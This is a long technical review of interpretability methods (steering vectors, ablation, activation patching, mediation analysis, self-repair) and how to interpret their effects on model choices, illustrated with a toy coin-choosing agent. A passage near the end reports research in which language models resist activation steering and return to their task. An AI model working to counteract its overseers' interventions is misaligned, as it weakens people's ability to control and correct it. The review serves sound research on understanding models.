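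For both models tried, the copies of the steered model moved farther towards acting on both tests. The extra shift in c was 0.025 for Qwen3-8B and 0.037 for gemma-3-12b on When2Call, and 0.050 and 0.074 on the free-form test. The difference is small, but it had the same sign in every training run, so it is probably real. In Qwen3-8B, learning only to favour Yes produced half of the shift on When2Call and three quarters of it on the free-form test, so training a model to prefer a word can apparently also make it somewhat readier to act.

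The benefits of steering don't show that it does more than change the answer word. Steering towards acting by a fixed amount lowered accuracy on 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. When the researchers chose the sign and strength of steering from 50 labelled examples of each benchmark, accuracy fell on only one. But adding a constant, chosen in the same way, to the answer token's score did as well or better on 19 of the 20 combinations where they could try it. This adjustment can't be used on free-form answers, where no single token represents acting.

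### Did the model's confidence change, or its rule for using it?

An agent with evidence for an answer still needs a rule for deciding whether to give that answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a steering effect comes from changing a model's confidence and how much from changing this rule.

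They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them did. They measured the model's confidence in an option as its output probability, rescaled to match how often answers with similar probabilities were right on a separate set of questions.

To build the steering vector, they took questions the model had answered correctly and computed the margin between its confidence in the best answer and its confidence in abstaining. They subtracted the average activations on 25 questions with a small margin from the average on 25 with a large margin. They scaled the vector to 3% of the normal length of the activations, multiplied it by a factor m between −2 and 2, and tested it on 500 other questions.

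Averaged over eleven layers, the model abstained on 66.5% of questions at m = −2, about 28% without steering and 7.0% at m = 2. Compared with no steering, the log-odds of abstaining rose by about 1.6 at m = −2 and fell by about 1.6 at m = 2, which is nearly symmetrical, as the additive model predicts. The model's accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% as it abstained less.

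The researchers then used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity. They defined two such quantities:

M₁ = change in highest confidence in a real answer − change in confidence in abstaining

M₂ = P(abstain at confidence C, steered) − P(abstain at confidence C, unsteered).

M₁ represents a change in confidence. For M₂, they fitted the probability of abstaining against C, the highest confidence in a real answer, with and without steering, and took the difference between the two curves at the same C. It represents a change in the rule. Finally, they fitted

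log-odds of abstaining = r · m + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂,

where r is any effect of steering that passes through neither quantity. Multiplying the effect of steering on each quantity by that quantity's effect on abstaining gives the size of each path:

| Path | Effect of m on the quantity | Effect of the quantity on log-odds | Size of the path | Size divided by the total effect of −0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
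| Confidence, M₁ | 0.11 | −5.15 | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Rule, M₂ | −0.0038 | 56.6 | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Neither | | | −0.32 | 39% |

The researchers conclude that steering works mainly by redistributing confidence. The percentages add up to more than 130%, so they are not shares of a whole; the researchers note that effects in a logistic model don't simply add up. Dividing each path's percentage by the sum of all three would give about 50% for confidence, 20% for the rule and 29% for neither.

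The estimate for the rule is also hard to interpret. A change of one percentage point in M₂ is by definition a one-point change in the predicted probability of abstaining, or about 0.05 in log-odds near the unsteered rate of 28%. The fitted coefficient implies a change of 0.57, more than ten times as much, so M₂ probably also reflects other effects of steering.

Kumaran and colleagues state that a causal reading assumes that no unmeasured factor distorts the relationships and that steering changes confidence before confidence changes the choice. They compared each question with itself to remove stable differences between questions, and the two quantities were only weakly correlated (r = −0.24). The confidence path made up about 71% of the total after they controlled for difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o or Gemma itself answered the question correctly.

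The assumption about order is the weakest, because M₁ and the choice come from the same output probabilities. The model always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when it was more confident in abstaining than in any real answer. M₁ is the change in the margin between these confidences, so almost anything that makes the model abstain less will appear to work through M₁.

Suppose the model gives its best answer a probability of 0.40, the other three answers 0.10 each and abstaining 0.30. An intervention that only halves the odds of the token "5", which stands for abstaining, changes these to about 0.47, 0.12 each and 0.18. The margin between the best answer and abstaining rises from 0.10 to 0.29, which the analysis would count as a gain in confidence. But the model's confidence in its best answer relative to the other three hasn't changed, because that answer has 57% of the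 four answers' combined probability both before and after.

The researchers' own results with GPT-4o show the same problem. They told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. When they measured confidence in an earlier run with no option to abstain, abstaining correlated about equally strongly with the threshold (0.63) and with confidence (−0.69). When they measured confidence during the threshold task, the correlations were 0.11 with the threshold and −0.91 with confidence. They conclude that confidence measured during the task already reflects the instruction about when to abstain. In the steering experiment, they also measured confidence while the model could abstain.

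A better test would apply the vector while the model answers questions with no option to abstain, and see whether its confidence in its answer rises. The threshold task could then provide a numerical prediction. For GPT-4o, leaving aside a small effect of difficulty, the threshold at which the model abstained half the time was

T* = 1.80 · C − 97.6,

with both in percentage points. At a confidence of 80%, it already abstained half the time when the threshold was 46%. For Gemma, the multiplier was 0.66. If steering raises Gemma's confidence by 10 points when it can't abstain, its switch point in the threshold task should therefore rise by 6.6 points. If the switch point rises without any increase in confidence, the vector has changed the rule or the appeal of the token "5".

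### What a confidence report measures

A model's stated confidence may partly reflect its willingness to give the answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence before telling them that they would choose whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. In four models on two sets of questions, ratings in words such as "likely" predicted this later choice better than they predicted whether the answer was correct, with differences in AUC from 0.05 to 0.26. Confidence computed from output probabilities mostly showed no such difference.

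If a model abstains whenever its rating falls below some threshold, the rating will predict abstaining very well even if it is only a noisy estimate of whether the answer is right. To test whether the ratings contain anything else, Kumaran removed the part that output probabilities could explain. What remained still predicted abstaining but was close to chance at predicting correctness. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to these ratings also changed how often the model abstained.

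A direction labeled "confidence" may thus combine evidence about the answer with readiness to commit to it. If so, steering along it changes both, and we can't determine from the resulting choices how much of the effect comes from each.

### Which tests tell the explanations apart?

The table gives the results to expect if, with the original wording, steering makes an agent act more often, for example by using a tool or giving an answer. The last column requires a run in which the agent reports or reveals its evidence but is not given the choice to act.

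| What steering changes | Sensitivity | Acting under reversed wordings | Evidence measured in a separate run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the evidence better | Rises | Follows the evidence more closely | Separates good from bad cases better |
| The evidence for acting looks stronger | Unchanged | Rises | Shifts towards acting |
| The agent requires less evidence | Unchanged | Rises | Unchanged |
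| The agent prefers the word "Yes" | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged |

Dong and colleagues' measurements cover the first two columns of results. They make a gain in sensitivity unlikely and show that a preference for Yes explains much of the shift. They can't determine whether the rest occurs because the evidence looks stronger to the model or because the model requires less of it. Kumaran and colleagues set out to make that distinction, but their mediation analysis can't do so because they measured confidence in the same run as the choice.

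## What do ablations add, and why can they disagree with steering?

Steering tests whether changing an internal quantity is sufficient to change a choice, while ablation tests whether that quantity is necessary for the choice. Both findings apply only to the situations tested, since an agent's choice may depend on a direction at one end of a sweep but not at the other.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports both steering and ablation tests on a single direction, taken from layer 40 of an 80-layer language model. Adding the direction made the model's answers derail. The researchers then projected it out at all 80 layers, and derailed answers fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one run and from 23 to 5 in another. Projecting out a random direction changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 answers in each run, but the derailing persisted. The original direction therefore accounts for most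 of the derailing, though some remains after it is removed.

Resampling can test whether a component is necessary or sufficient, depending on the direction of copying. *reward-lens* (2026) describes this for models that score answers. Copying a component's value from a run with the worse answer into a run with the better one tests whether the preference depends on the component. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the component can produce the preference by itself.

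### What should replace the component?

Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that replacing a component's value deletes the information the component carried and can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The network may respond as if it had received a different input, or it may get a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the choice depends on the component.

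To separate the two, Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces the component's output on every input. Any constant deletes all the component's information about the input, so any extra damage from another replacement must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end in "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 18% as much as the component's output on a random input, and 33% as much as its average output. Most of the measured damage therefore came from spoofing with all three standard methods.

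Replacing activations with their average can do significantly more damage than setting them to zero, as *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports for networks that classify small images.

The earlier coin example, with log-odds of 0.5x − 4 and a switch point of 8 coins, shows what each method does to a choice curve. One component again contributes 0.3x and others 0.2x, and the sweep runs from 3 to 13 coins:

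| Replacement | Switch point | Slope | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20 | 0.2 | Zero may signal "no coins" instead of "no information" |
| Projecting out the direction | 20 | 0.2 | As for zero, and later layers may restore the direction |
| The average | 8 | 0.2 | It hides a constant offset and may match no real input |
| The value from a random level | 8 | About 0.16 | The random values add noise, which flattens the curve further |
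| The value from 4 coins | 14 | 0.2 | Other components still carry the true number, so the signals conflict |

Zeroing and projecting out give the same curve here because the component carries only the number of coins. If it carried other information, projecting out one direction would leave the rest intact. Resampling from a level x′ allows the most detailed prediction, because the switch point should be 20 − 1.5x′ for every x′ the researcher tries.

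Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. They compare a component's value on a true statement with its value on a matching false one, and define the dose of a replacement value v as

λ = (v − midpoint)/(original value − midpoint),

where the midpoint lies halfway between the two values. A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the value from the other statement.

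Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −3 on the true statement and −1 on the false one, and leaves the neuron further toward "false" than it was on either statement. Zeroing therefore acts like steering with a different strength on each input, and the experimenter chose neither strength.

### The grid-world null result

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move to a goal square on a text grid. They trained a small neural network to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. On 11-by-11 grids, it identified 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Even on the largest grids, its predicted goal position was less than two steps off on average.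 On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map. This suggests that the agent acts on an imperfect internal map, but the evidence is only correlational.

To test whether the activations control the action, the researchers built pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the goal or the agent. They kept only pairs where the agent moved correctly on both grids and no single move was right on both. They then copied activations from one grid to the other at layer 7, 15 or 23, either for the whole grid, for only the changed squares, or for the tokens just before and after the model's written reasoning. The action changed in 0 of 456 runs. It also stayed the same in all 144 control runs, where both grids called for the same action.

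The null result shows only that replacing the activations at one of these layers and sets of tokens was not enough. It does not show that the agent ignores the goal's position. The agent moved differently on the two grids of every pair, so some of its activations must carry the difference.

Information can take several routes through a language model because later tokens read from earlier ones at every layer. If a researcher replaces the grid's activations at layer 7, later tokens may have read the original positions at earlier layers. If she replaces only the tokens before the reasoning, the model can still read the original grid.

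A patch could also make an action less likely without changing which action the model chooses. Arghal and colleagues note that the model is almost certain of its action once it has finished reasoning. If the log-odds of that action are 7, lowering them by 3 reduces its probability only from 99.9% to 98.2%. The researchers also report no change in the distribution of actions, but a change this small is easy to miss. Patching near a switch point, where two moves are about equally likely, would be a far more sensitive test.

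Patching all layers at once always changed the action when the researchers patched the grid's tokens or the token just before the action. This is unsurprising, because replacing the whole grid's activations at every layer amounts to showing the model the other grid, and replacing every layer's activations at the last token copies over a finished decision. These tests confirm that the procedure can change an action. The 144 control runs can't confirm this, since a patch that did nothing would also leave the action unchanged.

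Tests between these extremes would be more informative. Replacing the whole grid's activations at the first layer should change the action, because it is equivalent to changing the input. Repeating the replacement at each successive layer would show by which layer the later tokens have the grid information they need. At layer 7, a researcher could instead gradually add later tokens to the patch until the action changes, which would show which tokens hold the copied information.

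### Two components that can each do the job

Redundancy can make steering work and ablation fail. Suppose two components both read the number of coins, and the network uses the larger reading:

log-odds of A = 0.5 · max(x₁, x₂) − 4.

Normally x₁ and x₂ both equal x, so the switch point is 8. Adding 3 to the first reading makes the larger one x + 3 and moves the switch point to 5. Setting the first reading to zero changes nothing, because the second still gives x. The table compares this rule with two others:

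| How the network combines the readings | Add 3 to the first | Subtract 3 from the first | Set the first to zero | Set both to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the larger | 5 | 8 | 8 | Flat, A chosen 2% of the time |
| Uses the smaller | 8 | 11 | Flat, A chosen 2% of the time | Flat, A chosen 2% of the time |
| Uses their average | 6.5 | 9.5 | 16, with half the slope | Flat, A chosen 2% of the time |

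A researcher who only added to the first reading and then ablated it would find that adding shifts the switch point by three coins and that the choice doesn't need the component. Subtracting from the reading would show how the rules differ, and ablating both components together would show that the choice does need the number of coins.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the same contrast with logic gates. If either of two components is enough to produce an output (an OR gate), corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings the output back. If the output needs both (an AND gate), corrupting either one removes the output, and restoring only one does not bring it back.

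The maze agent responded when the researchers subtracted the cheese vector but not when they added it. The rule that uses the smaller reading would produce this pattern, but so would hiding the cheese, so the result doesn't show that the agent uses such a rule.

### Self-repair

Components that contribute little in the intact network can also take over after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one of a language model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, another attention layer increased its effect. Testing monkeys soon after silencing a brain area helped because they took time to compensate, but testing soon after an ablation doesn't help with a network, which compensates within a single run.

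*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair by comparing a component's direct contribution to the output with the effect of removing it. If an attention head, one unit of an attention layer, directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-documented case in GPT-2-small, again with sentences about who gave what to whom. Three heads help write the correct name. The model's log-odds of the correct name over the other are 2.57, and removing all three heads changes them by only 0.28. Earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads. Removing these as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

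To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much the effect of removing each head increases once the main three are gone. Ranking heads by this increase separated backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance, while the best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but didn't reveal the backups, so the method isn't just detecting general disruption. When the researchers removed the main heads and held the backups they had found at their original outputs, the preference for the correct name fell sharply, as expected if the backups had been compensating.

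Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair needs no special mechanism. In four language models judging whether statements were true, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Many later units counteracted these neurons even in the intact model, so weakening the neurons also weakened the counteraction. In Gemma-2-9B, one such unit lowered the score of the correct answer by 2.1 in the intact model and raised it by 3.9 after the researchers pushed the main neurons far enough in the opposite direction.

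They describe each later unit's contribution as

contribution = own + γ · λ,

where λ is the dose applied to the main neurons, "own" is the part that does not depend on it, and a negative γ means that the unit opposes them. Of 81 later units, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at ½ and −½. The predictions explained 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. As the researchers acknowledge, these doses lie between the fitted ones, so another smooth curve might have done as well. The four models also faced only a single task.

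A backup that looks dormant may fit this formula too. With own = 1 and γ = −1, a unit contributes nothing in the intact model, where λ = 1, and contributes 1 when ablation reduces λ to 0. Other cases seem to involve both a backup and reduced opposition. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads one at a time from the language model Pythia-410M. The backup heads responded more strongly, and the heads that had been suppressing the copied word almost stopped suppressing it.

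If the compensation is proportional to the change in the main component, steering that component triggers it too, so the measured effect of steering already includes it. The earlier formula for predicting an ablation from steering should then still work. A backup that acts only once the signal has almost vanished would make the ablation's effect smaller than predicted. In the earlier example, ablation should lower the log-odds by 3 and raise the switch point by six coins. If such a backup restored 60% of the loss, the log-odds would fall by only 1.2 and the switch point would rise by 2.4 coins.

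### Three interventions on one quantity

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, applied steering, erasure and interchange to the same property, whether an answer is correct. They trained probes on questions about common misconceptions, each paired with correct and incorrect answers.

For steering, they added the probe's direction while Qwen2-7B answered new questions. The error rate rose from 56% to 61% at m = −5 and fell from 56% to 52% at m = 5. The difference between the two settings was 9.1 points before rounding, compared with 0.8 points for a random direction and 0.3 for a direction at right angles to the probe's. Across six models, the difference ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

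To test erasure, they projected out the direction that separates correct from incorrect answers and checked whether a probe could still distinguish the two. In all five models tested, the probe's AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51, which is about chance.

For interchange, they searched for a small set of directions where swapping the values between a correct and an incorrect answer would reverse the prediction of which was correct. The swaps worked best with one to five directions, depending on the model. In four of the five models, using 32 directions worked noticeably worse.

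The three methods agreed that a small part of the activations holds the correctness signal, but Cho and colleagues warn that only interchange indicates how many dimensions the signal occupies. Erasing one direction is enough to hide a two-way distinction from a linear probe, even if the network represents the distinction in several dimensions.

The methods also measured different outcomes, and only the steering experiments measured how often the model's own answers were wrong. The erasure experiments showed that the probe depends on the direction. That result was almost guaranteed, because erasure is designed to remove what a linear probe can read. Testing whether the model itself depends on the direction would require erasing it while the model answers and counting the errors.

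### Models that return to the task while steering continues

Models can also resist steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain everyday subjects while boosting a sparse-autoencoder feature for an unrelated topic at every generated token. Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself in 3.8% of its runs with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer, although the steering continued. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. There were no restarts in 7,892 runs without steering. The researchers counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed any silent recovery.

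Reading its own text seems to be enough to make the model restart. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of runs, versus 2 to 3% of comparable steered runs. Those attempts improved the answer about 95% of the time, versus 50% under steering.

Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. The relevance score of the steered model's text averaged 8.7 with no prior text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The on-topic passage was as long as the corrected text, so recent context accounts for only about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction may be a stronger cue, or the model may counteract the steering internally.

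They also identified 26 features that might help the model recover. Setting these to zero lowered the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing similar random features gave a rate of 4.2%. The features therefore contribute, but most recoveries happen without them.

Recovery at this rate would hardly affect a sweep. If steering moves the switch point from 8 to 5 coins and the model returns to its usual behaviour in 3.8% of runs, the measured switch point would be about 5.1. Instructing the model to get back on track whenever it went off topic raised the recovery rate to 14.8%, which would put the measured switch point at 5.4. But the model has no time to recover when its choice is read from the first word of its answer, so an experimenter should also measure the choice after the model has written out its reasoning.

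### Which results support which conclusion?

| Effect of steering | Effect of ablation | What the results support | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the switch point | Changes the curve by the amount predicted from steering | The choice normally depends on this direction in the tested situations | Repeat with another replacement value |
| Moves the switch point | None | The direction can affect the choice, but the network may have a backup or rarely use this route | Ablate suspected backups together, or hold later components at their original values |
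| None | Changes the curve | The choice may need this component along with others, or the replacement may have done general damage | Steer in both directions, and ablate random directions |
| None | None | The network may not use the direction, or may spread the information over several layers and tokens | Patch larger groups, close to the switch point |

If steering works but replacing the component with its average has no effect, a researcher should rule out a constant offset, as described earlier, before looking for a backup.

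## When does a predictable shift mislead about the mechanism?

An intervention can move a switch point by exactly the predicted amount and still reveal little about how the network normally chooses. Earlier sections described some reasons, such as a backup component or a preference for one answer word. Other reasons involve the steered activations, the choice of vector, and the inputs and settings used to measure the shift.

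### Activations that no input produces

Steering can give a network activations that it never computes on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call these activations divergent. An experimenter can easily produce them just by recombining natural values. Suppose the natural activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues also tested three common interventions on language models, including adding a difference of means, and all three moved the activations away from their natural distribution.

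*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, a steered activation almost surely differs from every activation a prompt can produce. The number of possible prompts is limited, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and a shifted point has zero probability of landing exactly on one of them. Even a vector designed to reproduce another prompt's activation almost surely fails to do so at the next token. In three language models, a method that recovers prompts from their activations found no prompt that matched the steered activations.

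The proof concerns exact matches, so it applies even to changes too small to affect a choice. Different activations can also lead to the same answer. The proof therefore doesn't show that steering distorts how a network chooses.

Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless from harmful divergence. Divergence is harmless if the later layers ignore it. For example, if they read only the sign of a number, raising it from 2 to 5 does no harm, even if 5 never occurs together with the other activations. Divergence is harmful when it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. Whether divergence matters depends on the claim, since a change that doesn't affect the answer can still mislead someone studying the intermediate steps.

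Their main example is a small network with four activations, h₁ to h₄, and three units:

r₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

r₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

r₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The network answers A if the three units sum to more than zero. There are two natural inputs of kind A and two of kind B, and the difference between their means is v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Input | Activations | r₁, r₂, r₃ | Sum |
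|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first, plus v | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, plus v | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Adding v turns both B inputs into A. But the first one becomes A only because of r₃, which no natural input activates.

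Grant and colleagues then move each steered activation to the nearest weighted average of the natural A activations. Both become (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the sum drops to zero, and the answer is no longer A. They take this as confirmation that the original effect came from leaving the natural range. This is not clear, because the network doesn't classify (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) as A even though it is the average of the two natural A activations. The correction also undoes the second flip, even though that flip used r₁, a unit that a natural A input also uses.

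A hidden pathway may also do nothing until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, with a score of r₃ + c − 1, where c depends on the context. After steering, the first B input gives C whenever c is above 0.75. Without steering, none of the four inputs gives C unless c is above 1.25. An experimenter who tested only contexts with c below 0.75 would see ordinary A answers and miss the change.

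The same thing could happen in a sweep. Suppose the coin agent's log-odds are

0.5x − 4 + max(0, z − 3),

and z equals 3 on every natural input. Steering that adds m to z moves the switch point by two coins per unit of m and leaves the slope unchanged. A researcher who measured the effect at m = 1 would predict the switch point at m = 2 perfectly, although z plays no part in the agent's normal choices. Subtracting from z would reveal the problem, because it has no effect, and so would replacing z with its average.

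The basic control is to measure how far natural activations extend along the vector and keep the steered ones within that range. Mini and colleagues' edit of channel 55, which set it to about nine times its usual value near the cheese, would fail this test. But activations can stay within the range along one direction and still form an unnatural combination, as in the circle example, where each number is within its own natural range but the pair is not. It also helps to check whether steering activates units that are inactive on natural inputs.

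Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for interventions that swap values along learned directions. While learning the directions, they add a penalty for the distance between each altered activation and the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the swaps less accurate. In an artificial task with ten classes, training with the penalty alone gave a divergence of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for training on behaviour alone, and it produced directions that worked better on classes left out of training. The researchers caution that lower divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general method for telling harmful cases from harmless ones.

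### Quantities that lie on a curve

Adding a fixed vector assumes that a quantity increases in the same direction everywhere. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports quantities for which this is false. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The averages for the seven days form a loop in calendar order, as do those for the months. The averages for letters and ages form open curves.

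The researchers then moved the activations from one average to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along a smooth curve fitted through the averages. The model's answers passed through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated words combined were sometimes more likely than any single day, month, letter or age.

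The geometry of a circle helps explain the jumps. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle, Monday and Thursday would be about 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them would be only 22% as far from the centre as the days are, so it would not clearly correspond to any day.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured how natural the answers were by adding up how far the output probabilities strayed from the model's usual ones along each path. The total was 2.6 to 3.0 times as large for the straight line as for the curve, depending on the task. They also did the reverse, searching for activations that would make the answers change in the natural order. For weekdays, these activations matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the straight line.

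A similar effect appeared in a network that predicts video frames of a car climbing a hill. Steering in a straight line blurred the car and then made it jump to its destination, while steering along the curve moved it smoothly. Both paths have the same endpoints, so an experimenter who checked only those would miss the difference.

A curved representation can also give a sweep an unexpected shape. Suppose the coin agent represents x coins as a point on a circle, at an angle of 10 degrees per coin, and the later layers read only the angle. A vector that makes 8 coins look like 10 also makes 6 look like 8, so the switch point moves from 8 to 6, as it would if every number looked two coins larger. But the same vector makes 2 coins look like 3 rather than 4. At 2 coins, the researcher would expect the agent to choose the coins 12% of the time but would observe 8%. She might wrongly conclude that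 the vector does something other than raise the apparent number of coins.

To check for this, she can plot the average natural activation at each level of the sweep and see whether the points form a curve. If they do, she can steer along the curve and test intermediate strengths. She needs to know the value of the quantity for each input, which is easy for ages but hard for something like how strongly a goal attracts the agent. Wurgaft and colleagues studied dates, letters, ages and positions, so it is still an open question whether goals are represented on curves.

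### Preference and coherence

A shift can also come from damage to the output. Xu and colleagues separate the two by tracking preference, which is the log-odds between a pair of possible answers, alongside

utility = ln((P₁ + P₂)/(1 − P₁ − P₂)),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the two answers. Since the total P₁ + P₂ declines under strong steering, so does utility. It is an imperfect measure of coherence, because a model asked for a restaurant review may also have moved to a different but perfectly sensible one.

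Their formulas for both quantities use the factor D(m), which represents activations leaving the region that the later layers can handle. The formulas fit the measurements well, with R² above 0.95 in most cases. But D(m) has three adjustable parameters for each steering direction, and the researchers infer it from the fitted curves instead of measuring how far the activations are from natural ones. The good fit is therefore weak evidence that activations leaving this region cause the pattern.

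The formula also affects the prediction for a switch point. As described earlier, if D(m) scales the whole log-odds, the switch point is unaffected. Xu and colleagues' fitted formula for preference includes a constant that D(m) does not scale. In the coin example, it might look like this:

log-odds = D(m) · (0.5x + a · m) − 4.

Without steering, D = 1 and the switch point is 8. Suppose a = 1 and steering at m = 1 also reduces D to 0.8. The vector alone would move the switch point to 6, but the damage cancels this shift, so the switch point stays at 8. If a = 0, the damage alone moves the switch point to 10, and a researcher could mistake this for a change in the agent's preferences.

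Steering in both directions helps to separate the vector's effect from the damage. With a = 1 and equal damage on each side, the switch points are 8 at m = 1 and 12 at m = −1. Their midpoint, 10, shows the damage, and half the difference, 2 coins, is the effect of the vector. This works only if the damage is equal, and Xu and colleagues do not assume that it is, since they use separate parameters for the two directions. It is safer to measure coherence at every strength and level of the sweep, and to draw conclusions only where it stays close to its unsteered value. Even then, coherent answers do not rule out a hidden pathway.

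### Different vectors with the same curve

In the additive model, a vector's effect on the log-odds is a = g · v, where g is the gradient, so many different vectors have the same effect. If g = (0.5, 0.5), the vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all give a = 1, although the first two are at right angles. Suppose the first activation represents how much the agent values the cheese and the second represents how near the cheese looks. Then (2, 0) changes only the value, (0, 2) changes only the apparent distance, and (1, 1) changes both, but all three produce the same choice curve at every strength.

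*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) extends this argument from one choice to all of a model's output scores. Let J be the matrix that describes how each score responds to each activation. If J · v₀ = 0, adding v₀ to a steering vector doesn't change the scores, so we can't tell from behaviour which of the two vectors we have. The proof uses the linear approximation and assumes that such a direction v₀ exists. A language model usually has more output scores than activations at a layer, so such a direction need not exist, but many directions may have effects too small to notice.

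One study tested whether adding random vectors at right angles to a steering vector changes the resulting text. It covered five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. With ten random vectors, the average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the study's 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. However, the added vectors had a length of 1, while the steering vector kept its original length. If that length were 10, the addition would turn the vector by only about 6 degrees. In another test, with 50 random directions, the average difference exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of trait and model.

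They also compared two ways of building a vector for each trait, with a more striking result. One used the difference of means, and the other used the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the vectors' effects never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. The result is convincing only for traits that both vectors clearly change, since two vectors that each do almost nothing would also appear equivalent.

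*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports similar evidence, with effects measured against unsteered answers. Vectors built for the same behaviours from seven styles of prompt pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall.

This limits what a comparison with random vectors can show. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with the gradient, so a steering vector with a cosine of only 0.1 would have about six times the effect of a random vector of the same length. Outperforming random vectors rules out the possibility that any vector of that length would have the same effect, and one of the tool-use vectors described earlier failed even that test. But a vector for some other property could outperform them too. A stricter comparison uses vectors built by the same recipe from other contrasts,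 especially ones that favour the same answer for a different reason.

Ablation can distinguish some vectors that steering can't, because its effect depends on how much of each direction the natural activations contain. In the example above, if the second activation is always zero, projecting out (0, 2) does nothing, while projecting out (2, 0) may change the choice. Testing in new situations also helps, because the gradient may differ there, and two vectors with the same effect in one sweep may have different effects in another. But if two quantities rise and fall together in every situation tested, neither method can show which one the network uses.

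### Averages that hide opposite effects

An average curve can be smooth even when the vector has opposite effects on different inputs. Suppose steering moves the coin agent's switch point from 8 to 4 on 70% of prompts and from 8 to 12 on the rest. In the pooled data, the switch point moves to about 5.7. A researcher might report a shift of 2.3 coins, although no prompt shifted by that amount.

To find out when this happens, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. In one data set, the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. For each behaviour, the thesis built a vector from 250 pairs of answers and measured its effect on each of 500 new questions.

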